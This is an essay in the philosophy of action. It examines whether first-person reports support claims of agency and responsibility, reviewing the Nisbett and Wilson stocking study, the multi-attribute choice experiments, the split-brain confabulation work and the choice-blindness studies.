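# Introspection as Evidence of Agency and Responsibility

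## What first-person reports are used to show about agency

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely have things happen to one. Most adults assume they have it, partly because it seems to them, from the inside, that they choose what to do, control their bodies while they do it, and could have done something else. These impressions also influence how they assign praise and blame. Since the 1970s, psychologists and neuroscientists have compared what people say about their own actions with independent measurements, and many of the measurements have contradicted the reports. A person who explains even a trivial act makes several claims at once, so how far a contradiction undermines the idea that someone is an agent, or deserves blame, depends on which claim was contradicted.

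Take a driver who goes through a red light on her way home. A police officer pulls her over and asks about it. She answers that she drove through, that she saw the light turn amber and decided then to keep going, that she did it because a van was close behind her, and that yes, she could have stopped. That answer contains five reports:

- What she did. One event can answer to many descriptions, and its agent may know it under only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* has the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar, intending the one and not the other. Had the driver never noticed the signal, she would have crossed the junction intentionally and run the light unintentionally.
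- That she did it. Her brakes did not fail, and no spasm moved her leg.
- When she decided. She puts the decision at the moment the light turned amber, before the car reached the line.
- Why she did it. The van is her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acted. A long day at work and a habit of taking this junction fast may also have been among the causes without being reasons of hers.
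- That she could have done otherwise.

A measurement can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. If a brain recording showed that she decided half a second earlier than she thinks, it would still be true that she drove through, quite possibly because of the van. Even if the van made no difference, she still drove through on purpose.

### Agency, control and responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as standard the view that exercising agency means acting intentionally, or doing something unintentionally by acting intentionally. An intention is the state that starts and guides an action and coordinates longer plans. Some philosophers once equated it with a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it, but most philosophers of action now think it is something more. The usual theory is that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause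 it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like Donald Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His mental state caused the movement, but he did not act. If this theory is correct, whether someone acted depends on facts about causes, and it is far from obvious that people can observe those facts in themselves.

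"Control" is harder to define. Levy (2024), in *Free Will*, reports that philosophers typically understand free will as whatever kind and degree of control a person needs to deserve praise or blame. This definition leaves open what that control consists of. One influential proposal is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. The driver has it if, for instance, she would have braked for a child on the crossing.

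Moral responsibility here means the relation to an action that makes it proper to hold someone accountable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from causal responsibility. A person who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. According to the encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists require both control and some knowledge, such as knowledge of what one is doing and of the moral reasons that bear on it. These examples do not include knowledge of what caused one's action, and whether responsibility requires such knowledge is an important question.

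Philosophers interpret the driver's last report, that she could have stopped, in different ways. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Libertarians hold that free action requires determinism to be false, so they will want her report to mean that she might have braked even with everything up to that moment, including her brain, exactly as it was. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true. Older compatibilists took the report to mean only that she would have braked if she had chosen to. Critics can object that the same may also be true of someone acting under an overwhelming compulsion. Other compatibilists follow Harry Frankfurt in denying that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt imagined a man who does something for his own reasons while a bystander, who would have forced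 him to do it if he had wavered, never has to step in. The man could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible.

Automatic processes also complicate the driver's reports of when and why she acted. Dual-process accounts divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones, though their defenders disagree about how the two interact. Driving relies heavily on the fast ones. It can still be under her control, since the automatic routines serve a goal she holds consciously, such as getting home. But a fast process may leave her very little to report, and if an officer asks for a reason, she may give one that suggests she deliberated when she did not.

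### Introspection, experience and what people say

"It seemed to me that I chose" runs together three things that the experiments force apart.

Introspection is forming beliefs about one's own current or very recent mental states by a method others cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives this as roughly the minimum that philosophers agree on; they disagree about whether introspection must also be direct, take effort, or detect a state that already existed. At the roadside, a minute after the event, the driver is at best at the edge of what introspection covers. In court three months later, she is remembering. If she learns that she is angry by seeing her face in the mirror, she is not introspecting, because the officer could use the same method.

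Agentive experience is what it is like to act, choose, make an effort or be in control. Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, gives the example of someone who wakes to the smell of smoke. Her reaching feels like something she does, straining against a blocked door feels effortful, and turning right in the corridor feels up to her. Such experiences can be false. In a case from William James, a patient with an anaesthetised arm shuts his eyes and tries to raise it, unaware that it is being held down. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised that it has not moved. Agentive experience can also be missing. Bayne doubts that a person who crosses a busy road while engrossed in conversation has any experience of agency in the crossing, although crossing a road clearly takes agency of some kind. Mylopoulos and Shepherd, in *Agentive Phenomenology*, complain that researchers often use "sense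 of agency" and "sense of control" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell which experience an experiment has measured.

A self-report is what a person says about her own states, reasons or actions, whatever the source. The driver's report may come from introspection, from memory, from a general idea of why people run lights, or from a wish to avoid a fine. Experimenters can collect self-reports, but they cannot collect introspections directly. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes the working rule in cognitive science: investigators treat reports as data to explain rather than taking them at face value, and when a report conflicts with the best model built from behaviour and brain measurements, they side with the model. The rule is sensible, but it means that investigators cannot tell from a false report alone where the error arose. Psychologists call a report confabulation if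 it is sincere but explains an action by something other than what produced it.

### The sceptical argument

With these terms in hand, the argument that the experiments seem to support is short:

1. People credit themselves with agency, and with the control that responsibility needs, largely on first-person evidence.
2. That evidence fails when researchers check it against an independent measure.
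3. So first-person evidence cannot ground judgements of agency or responsibility.

The philosopher John Doris makes a closely related argument. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2016), he argues that if the orthodox view of responsible agency is right and the psychological research is accurate, people typically fail to meet the requirements of responsible agency. Doris calls the orthodox view "reflectivism", which a review of *Talking to Our Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains as the view that human agency consists in judging and acting under the direction of self-conscious reflection. Doris accepts the research and rejects reflectivism. In *A Limited Skeptical Threat*, May (2018) replies that the debunking argument is so broad that the sciences do not compel anyone to accept it.

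Step 1 is more plausible for some reports than for others. Bayne supports it by pointing to people with schizophrenia who believe that an outside force controls their movements. One patient said that his fingers picked up the pen but that he did not control them. If the belief in control disappears along with the experience of control, perhaps the experience supported the belief. Elizabeth Anscombe, however, argued that people know what they are doing without observation or inference. If she was right, the driver does not infer from evidence that she is pressing the accelerator, so bad evidence would not undermine her knowledge that she is. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action objects that bodily sensation must surely play some role. Another reply to Step 1 is that the officer did not need the driver's testimony to treat her as an agent. He saw the car hold its lane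 and speed, and she can use the same sort of evidence about herself.

The word "evidence" in step 2 covers too much. The best-known failures concern the causes of behaviour. Psychologists tend to describe these as failures of introspection, but few philosophical accounts put causes among the things that introspection is especially good at, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Even Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the psychologists whose 1977 review did most to spread doubt about self-knowledge, thought that people could know their attitudes and sensations with near certainty. But this defence concedes that introspection may not tell people why they acted, which is often what the officer, the court and the driver's family care about. The defence may also fail for attitudes. Peter Carruthers argues that people who make up a reason often ascribe to themselves a judgement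 they never made, which is an error about an attitude.

Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and thinks that most people make large and lasting mistakes even about their current conscious experience. Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, responds that we trust perception until it is shown to be wrong and should treat introspection the same way. That seems a fair place to start, but it doesn't help much where researchers have already found an error by experiment.

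Most philosophers reject the move from step 2 to step 3. One issue is what kind of error the experiments expose. Bayne distinguishes superficial error, in which the mechanism behind an experience misfires, from deep error, in which it produces false experiences even when it works normally in a normal environment. James's patient suffers a superficial error, and so, apparently, does a participant whom experimenters have carefully misled. Step 3 requires either deep error or misfires so common in ordinary life that nobody could rely on the mechanism, and a laboratory trick establishes neither. Levy makes a related point against the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who held that people merely infer that their conscious thoughts cause their actions. Wegner relied on cases in which people act without feeling that they are acting, or feel that they are acting when they are not. People can also perceive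 without the experience of perceiving, or have that experience without perceiving, but nobody concludes that the two are causally unconnected.

One can also accept, as Doris does, that people are bad witnesses to their own actions but deny that responsibility requires good ones. He argues that responsible agency emerges in conversation with others, which lets people who are quite ignorant of themselves still live by their values. Ordinary judgements about forgetting support a similar view. In an example from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, Randy promises to buy bourbon on the way to work, starts thinking about a paper and drives past the shop. He never decided to break the promise, so he has no such decision to report, yet he seems to owe an apology. Akeel Bilgrami, by contrast, argues that we can hold people responsible only if they know the beliefs and desires that make sense of their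 actions. He concludes that since we can sometimes hold them responsible, they must sometimes have this knowledge, but a sceptic will reply that this assumes what is in dispute.

Mylopoulos and Shepherd report that most philosophers see little threat to free will in the experiments on the timing of decisions and on the feeling of will. Ignorance of causes is more worrying when people would reject those causes if they knew about them. Levy describes a strand of social psychology that suggests people are in this position. If the driver went through the light because of something she would never count as a reason, it is doubtful that she was responding to reasons at all, and her report about the van hides this problem.

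### How to check a report

Everything in step 2 depends on having something to check the report against. Researchers have three main ways to get it.

Researchers can test first-person reports about causes by manipulating the supposed cause. For example, they could put drivers in a simulator and have a van closely follow half of them, keeping everything else the same. If equal shares of both groups run a red light, the van made no difference on average, whatever the drivers say. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used a similar method in a 1977 study of judgements about a supposed job applicant, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Participants who expected to meet the applicant judged the applicant's flexibility quite differently from those who did not, but denied that the expectation had influenced them. They also said that hearing about a spilled cup of coffee had affected how sympathetic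 the applicant seemed, when it had not. Because the method compares groups, it can show that a factor mattered on average without showing what influenced a particular person.

Researchers can check a first-person report by measuring the process while it runs. In 1978 Hamilton and Sanford showed people pairs of letters and asked whether each pair was in alphabetical order, as MO is and RP is not. Participants then described how they had reached each answer. When they said they had run through a stretch of the alphabet, they had taken longer to answer the longer the stretch they reported. When they said they had simply known, they had answered fast, however far apart the letters were. The reports matched the response times, which shows that self-reports do not always fail. This method requires a measure that researchers trust more than the report. For pain, no physiological marker generally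 overrides a patient's word. A brain signal that comes before a movement is likewise only as informative as the theory of what the signal is.

Finally, they can compare the agent with an observer. Privileged access is knowledge of one's own mind that is better than an equally informed observer could have, so a natural test is to ask such an observer to explain the agent's behaviour. For example, researchers can tell strangers about the amber light and the van, then ask why a driver might have kept going. Nisbett and Bellows ran this comparison too, and the strangers' guesses about what would influence a judgement closely matched the participants' accounts of what had influenced theirs. A match alone doesn't show that agents lack privileged access, because a driver who introspects accurately will also agree with a stranger who guesses well. It is evidence against privileged access when agent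 and observer make the same mistakes, which researchers can identify only if someone has manipulated the cause.

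## Shoppers who explained their choice of stockings

In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson posed as consumer researchers in shops and tried to test whether a garment's smell changes how people rate it. The attempt failed, but they noticed that people's choices depended on where each garment lay. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two versions of the survey. In one, 378 passers-by judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 judged four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Each person said which item was the best quality and then explained the choice.

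From left to right, shoppers chose the four pairs of stockings 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the time, which works out at 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 people. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, quotes these percentages from a 1978 follow-up paper. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look, as if they had misheard the question or the interviewer were mad.

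It is not clear why position mattered. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers are used to looking around before they commit, which favours whatever they come to last. Later studies have had mixed results. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found the preference for the rightmost item only in one specific spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues found it among people taking chopsticks in a Japanese university cafeteria and groceries in Japanese supermarkets, but an earlier study of Californian supermarkets had found that shoppers favour the middle. Preferring the rightmost item is therefore not a general rule among shoppers, but the argument about self-knowledge requires only that position made a difference to those 52 people.

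### Explanations from a shared theory

Nisbett and Wilson concluded more broadly that people who explain a choice usually consult a theory about what causes what sort of response, rather than looking back at the process that produced the choice. They mostly share this theory with the people around them. Shoppers cite the sheerness of a pair of stockings, and not its place on the table, because only sheerness seems a plausible reason to like it. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case, and a stranger using the same theory would have guessed correctly too.

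If this is right, people should miss real influences that seem implausible and report plausible influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson found both errors in a series of small studies. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, learning the related word pair doubled the rate of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students mentioned the brand's fame or their mother's laundry but almost never the word pair, although nearly all of them could still remember it. In another study, people watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating.

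A study using a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* is probably better evidence for the theory than the stockings study. Readers said that a description of a baby's messy crib had made the passage more moving. Nisbett and Wilson compared them with readers whose copy lacked the description and found that it had made no difference. The readers who had not seen the description predicted that it would have had this effect, and their predictions were very close to the mistaken reports. Agents and outsiders made the same mistake, which counts against privileged access.

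Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies did not show that people could never report accurately. John Adair and Barry Spinner developed a version of the concern about looking silly in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981). They concluded that the data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell participants what kind of answer the experimenter wants. An interviewer who asks why you chose this pair presumably expects you to have a reason, and "it was on the end" sounds like a failure to take the survey seriously. The shoppers' failure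 to mention position is therefore weak evidence that they were unaware of its effect. Their denials under direct questioning are better evidence, though embarrassment could explain some of those too.

### How many shoppers were wrong, and about what

In a 1978 reply in the same journal, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies participants access to it. In the stocking study, for example, the evidence that position mattered is the uneven spread of choices across 52 people, which individual shoppers could not see because each chose only once.

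The spread also doesn't show what any particular shopper missed. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have picked each pair. Instead, 37 people picked one of the two pairs on the right, 11 more than the expected 26. Position might therefore have changed the choices of just 11 shoppers and had no effect on the other 41, in which case most of those who denied its influence were telling the truth. But the totals would look the same if position had made every shopper slightly more likely to choose a pair on the right.

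Nisbett and Wilson had recognised this difficulty. For the word pairs they calculated an "awareness ratio", the number of students who reported an influence divided by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. Across the eight target words the ratio ran from 0 to 244 per cent. Some people must have been wrong where it was 0, since the cue influenced several of them and none reported it, and where it was 244 per cent many more people reported an influence than the cue can have influenced. Smith and Miller also reanalysed Nisbett and Nancy Bellows's study of the supposed job applicant and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

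Position must have changed the choices of about 11 shoppers, but even they may have known their own reasons. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis (2015) distinguishes a person's "agential reasons", the considerations she acts on, from the facts that explain why those considerations moved her. Suppose that the last pair a shopper handled felt smoother to her because it was the last, and that she chose it for its smoothness and said so. She was wrong about the stockings, since they were all alike, and she didn't know why this pair felt smoother. But she was right that she chose it because she thought it was smoother. The pair's position is a reason why she chose it, but it is not her reason for choosing it. Sandis gives the example of a cow that dies of mad cow disease. The disease is the reason for the cow's death, but nobody would call it the cow's reason for dying. He complains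 that Nisbett and Wilson switched between asking people for their reasons and treating the answers as theories about causes.

This works only if the impression of smoothness came before the choice. The shopper may instead have settled on the last pair for no reason and then looked for something to say about it, and the study can't distinguish the two. Sandis thinks that position affects choice by changing what people believe about the goods, but that isn't always so. In an earlier experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, researchers got participants to pick items off shelves with a particular hand, without noticing, by putting a blood-pressure cuff on the other arm. Those using the right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63 per cent from the leftmost. They were presumably reaching for what was closest and had no view about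 which pair of scissors was better. But unlike Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they hadn't been asked to judge quality.

The philosopher Louise Antony argues instead, in *Degraded conditions* (2014), that many of the most cited studies test introspection where people have no reason for their decision. Choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings is an especially clear example, and someone who invents a reason for that choice may still report her reasons accurately when she has some. This reply works less well for the nightgowns, which really did differ. Position affected those choices too, although Nisbett and Wilson give the size of the effect only for the stockings.

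*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reappraisal of the stocking case in the journal *Philosophy*, attributes two fallacies to the sceptics. The first, "equivocal targets", is expecting introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process when its proper target is the process itself. The second, "equivocal mechanisms", is confusing introspecting a decision with reasoning about it or looking back on it. The point about targets seems right, because a shopper might be aware of comparing the pairs and still be unable to observe what influenced the comparison. The point about looking back is less helpful to anyone who wants to rely on self-reports, because Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, and few people, including police officers, ask for an explanation any sooner.

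### Testing people who had something to weigh

A better test would give people real considerations to weigh and measure how they weighed them. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no empirical programme was continuing its work. They responded by studying choice blindness, in which people fail to report that someone has secretly replaced their choice with the option they rejected. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists ran some studies of how people weigh considerations, but these studies assumed that everyone combines all the considerations in the same textbook way.

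Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, dropped that assumption. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in the United States. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of those three studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards people reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and which of three common shortcuts they had used. The researchers estimated the same things from the choices alone and compared these estimates with the reports.

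As a smaller example, suppose a renter cares about three attributes, each rated from 0 to 1, and gives them the weights below.

| Attribute | Her weight | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To find the value of a home, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

- Home A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.91
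- Home B: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

She narrowly prefers A. A researcher can't see her weights but can work them out from what she is willing to give up. For example, the researcher could offer her pairs of equally quiet homes in which one is always 0.2 larger. If she chooses the larger home until its kitchen is 0.8 worse, and then switches, 0.2 of size is worth 0.8 of kitchen to her, so size weighs four times as much as the kitchen.

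Real people are less consistent than that, so the model treats each choice as a matter of probability:

P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures how reliably she picks the option she values more. With β at 5, she has a 63 per cent chance of taking A under her true weights. If she weighted everything at 0.5, B would be the better home for her and the chance of her taking A would be only 22 per cent. Taking A is therefore nearly three times as likely under the true weights as under the equal ones. One choice is weak evidence, but these ratios multiply, so 100 choices can identify one set of weights quite precisely.

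Suppose she then reports weights of 0.9 for size, 0.4 for the kitchen and 0.5 for quiet. The correlation between her reported and fitted weights is 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. If she had reported 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, making the kitchen most important and size least, the correlation would have been −1. Someone who overstates every weight by the same amount still gets a correlation of 1, so Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. Her average gap is 0.1.

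Not everybody weighs attributes like this. Some people decide by a single attribute, and some treat every attribute they care about as equally important. Others consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts can change the choice. Someone who looks only at size takes A, while someone who counts the attributes on which each home is better takes B, by two to one. Combining the shortcuts with full weighing gives six possible methods. Only 40 per cent of participants weighed everything in the textbook way, so the older studies had been scoring most people against a method they probably weren't using.

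| Study | Mean correlation, reported and fitted weights | Same, without people who used one attribute | Reported the right method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

These correlations are high for an ability that people supposedly lack. They change little when people who used just one attribute are left out, as the middle column shows. About half of those choosing homes used only one, and they could get a perfect score by naming it. For each person's three most heavily weighted attributes alone, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People choosing films apparently had more trouble ranking the attributes that mattered most to them.

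They knew less about their method. People did two to three times better than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, but more than half still got it wrong. Errors in the model may explain part of the shortfall. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated decision-makers whose method they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for 80 to 90 per cent of them. So even someone with perfect self-knowledge would sometimes be marked wrong, but not nearly often enough to explain a score of 35 per cent.

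### Observers who saw the same choices

Accurate reports don't establish privileged access, because people might infer how they choose by watching their own choices, as anyone else could. In the last two of the five studies, Morris and colleagues therefore paired each new participant with someone from the earlier studies. These observers saw all 100 of that person's choices, pressed the same buttons and then reported the weights and method they thought the person had used. Unlike the original participants, they earned more money for better answers.

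The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to report the right method. This is the opposite of the *Rabbit, Run* result, and it goes against the claim that accurate self-reports are just lucky applications of a shared theory. But the observers learned a good deal about the choices of homes without any introspection, and the participants could have learned that much in the same way.

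The source of the rest of their advantage is less certain. They may have remembered earlier decisions about where to live, or had theories about themselves that a stranger would not share. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have reported more accurately, and observers with similar backgrounds should have guessed better, but neither was the case. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likelier explanation but say they have not ruled out the others. The advantage may also have come from participants knowing which rows of the table they had read and which they had skipped. Observers could have known this too with an eye tracker, so they were not quite as well informed as a test of privileged access requires.

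The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The experts were almost exactly right about method, expecting on average that 36 per cent of people would report it correctly, but they were far too pessimistic about weights. Their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty did worst, with an average of 0.32. The scepticism that Nisbett and Wilson encouraged seems to have spread, even among experts, well beyond the kind of case that supported it.

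People's accuracy varied widely around the averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing that Morris and colleagues measured explained much of the variation. People's ratings of their own insight did not predict their accuracy, so on this evidence, someone who feels sure she knows why she makes her choices is no more likely to be right than someone who doesn't.

The setting also made self-knowledge easier in some ways. The table listed every consideration, participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Someone walking around a flat has no such list of its attributes. People may also be less accurate, or less frank, about how they choose between job applicants.

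### A weight and a nudge in the same choice

The experiment with homes could not have detected an effect of position like the one on the stocking shoppers. Morris and colleagues shuffled which home appeared on which side, excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 per cent of the time, and left position out of their models. Because the stockings were identical, the stocking study could not have shown whether shoppers knew how much weight they gave to different features.

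Both findings can be true of one person. Suppose the renter also has a slight bias, which she has never noticed, that adds 0.15 to the value of whichever home is on the right. With B on the right, B comes to 0.95 against A's 0.91, and she will tend to take B. With A on the right, she will tend to take A. Over 100 choices with the sides shuffled, the bias largely cancels out, so her fitted weights stay close to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and her report of them still scores well. If asked why she took B, she will mention the kitchen and the quiet. She did weigh both, in about the proportions she thinks. But she would probably have taken A if it had been on the right, and if told this, she might well give the same worried look that the shoppers gave their interviewer.

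Neither study measured how strong such pulls are in ordinary choices, and their strength matters. If two options are identical, any pull will decide the choice. A pull of 0.15 can reverse this renter's preference only when the homes are close in value. If the size of Home A rises from 0.9 to 1, its value rises to 0.99, and she chooses it over B wherever the two homes appear. She is still responding to reasons, and she can say fairly accurately what they are.

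## People who explained choices they had not made

Nisbett and Wilson knew how their shoppers had chosen as a group, but not why any one of them had chosen as they did. A researcher who wants to show that one person's explanation is false has to know what that person did, and preferably why. Two neuroscientists, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, knew both when they tested a patient called P.S. in the 1970s.

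Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of P.S.'s brain to treat his epilepsy. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half produces speech. After this operation, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right half, so the patient can't say what it was, but his left hand can still respond to it.

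Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's foot on the right, then had him point to related pictures on a set of cards. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* explains that both halves of his brain could see all the cards. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he answered at once that the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". The researchers had picked the pictures, so they could be fairly sure that his left hand had pointed to the shovel because of the snow.

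Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly explains what the person does using whatever information reaches it. P.S.'s left hemisphere had seen a chicken's foot and his hand pointing to a shovel, but not the snow. If healthy people have the same system, they too should give confident false explanations whenever it lacks information about the real cause of an action.

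The experiment can't show how often that happens, because the surgery had cut off information that the two halves of a healthy brain exchange. P.S. was also the first such patient whose right hemisphere could read, according to the encyclopedia article *Michael Gazzaniga*. *Discovering the Unique Individuals Behind Split-brain Patient Anonymity* notes that the patients who recovered fastest, with the fewest complications, took part in the most experiments, so the sample wasn't random. The case does establish that someone can not know the cause of his own action, fail to notice that he doesn't know it, and give an explanation anyway.

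### The swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, elicited false explanations from healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials he used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had just rejected.

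The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked when it was botched. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13 per cent. Including swaps that people identified afterwards, in response to increasingly pointed questions, raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more than people with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. In an earlier version on a computer, an eye tracker confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would have spotted the change.

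Independent raters compared people's explanations for swapped faces with their explanations for faces they had chosen. The explanations for swapped faces were just as detailed, emotional and confident, and people said "I don't know" no more often. Some people mentioned features that only the swapped face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. These explanations cannot be true accounts of the original choice. Other explanations fitted only the original face, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn, so at least some people still had access to their original reason.

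This is better evidence of confabulation than the stocking study because it identifies which individuals were wrong. Many of these participants were also apparently mistaken about what they had chosen as well as why, whereas a shopper who credited the weave of her stockings knew which pair she had picked.

People's explanations of choices they had not made sound the same as their ordinary explanations, so a listener can't pick out the false ones by how they sound, which matters in courtrooms. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, on which people might be confabulating in ordinary cases too. The similarity doesn't support that conclusion, because someone who misremembers a phone number may recite it in the same tone as someone who remembers it correctly. The comparison also gives no estimate of how many ordinary explanations are false, and the renters whose reported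 priorities matched their choices are better evidence on that.

### Moral views, political views and later preferences

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, but *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (Keeling, 2018) describes a 2012 study by the same research group that used moral opinions instead. Participants rated their agreement with ethical statements from 1 to 9. The experimenters secretly reversed two of the statements, read them back as the participants' own views and asked for an explanation. Of all participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, so participants accepted between 35 and 69 per cent of the reversals. Two participants who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent went on to defend the opposite view, and one of them insisted that innocents should never be hurt. Strandberg, Hall and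 colleagues, in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, used the same method with a political survey, reversing three answers for each of 118 people.

A false belief about one's choice may also change one's later preferences. Psychologists had long thought that choosing something makes people like it more. Their evidence was that when people rate a set of items, choose between two of them and rate the set again, they tend to raise the chosen item and lower the rejected one. In a 2013 paper on choice blindness and preference change, Johansson and colleagues describe how Chen and Risen cast doubt on this evidence by having some people rate paintings twice and choose only at the end. If the ratings of the chosen and rejected paintings move apart even then, the choice can't be the cause. A more likely explanation is that ratings are imprecise. Someone who gives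 two paintings 6 out of 10 may like one slightly more, and both her second rating and her choice will tend to reflect that.

Swapped choices get around this problem. Suppose a participant picks face A, the experimenter hands her face B as the one she picked, and she later prefers B. She originally preferred A, so that preference can't have produced the shift. If people change sides more often after a swap than without one, their false belief about what they chose is probably responsible. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi and colleagues (2025) cite several reports of such shifts, in preferences for faces and in political attitudes, and two studies with contrary results. They suspect that the shifts come from people knowingly changing their minds and later forgetting what they first chose.

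### Not noticing and not saying

The headline figures count people who said nothing, but a person can notice a swap without mentioning it. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports a field study of pedestrians who identified someone from a lineup and were then told they had picked somebody else. At the time, 68 per cent said nothing. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40 per cent still showed no sign of noticing, so many of the silent people had either noticed at the time or realised later.

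Grassi and colleagues set out to measure this gap. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and in another, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. The researchers swapped the pictures after eight of the 30 choices. Participants looked at the resulting picture for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, then explained their choice aloud. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, showed participants all 30 pairs and asked which had involved a swap.

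| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly identified | 3% | 9% |

With photographs, people had evidently noticed most of the swaps they didn't mention. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, yet they later identified nearly seven out of eight on average. Nine of those ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. People who knowingly make up reasons are playing along rather than confabulating, because confabulation has to be sincere.

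Thirty of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special. The researchers had not yet revealed anything, so these 30 could not have worked out the swaps only after hearing about them. In the 2005 study, a similar opening question brought to light only one further swap, so it is risky to assume that people in the card-trick experiment were also keeping quiet about what they had seen. They had three swaps instead of eight, had only unfamiliar faces to remember, and could not blame a computer for the changes.

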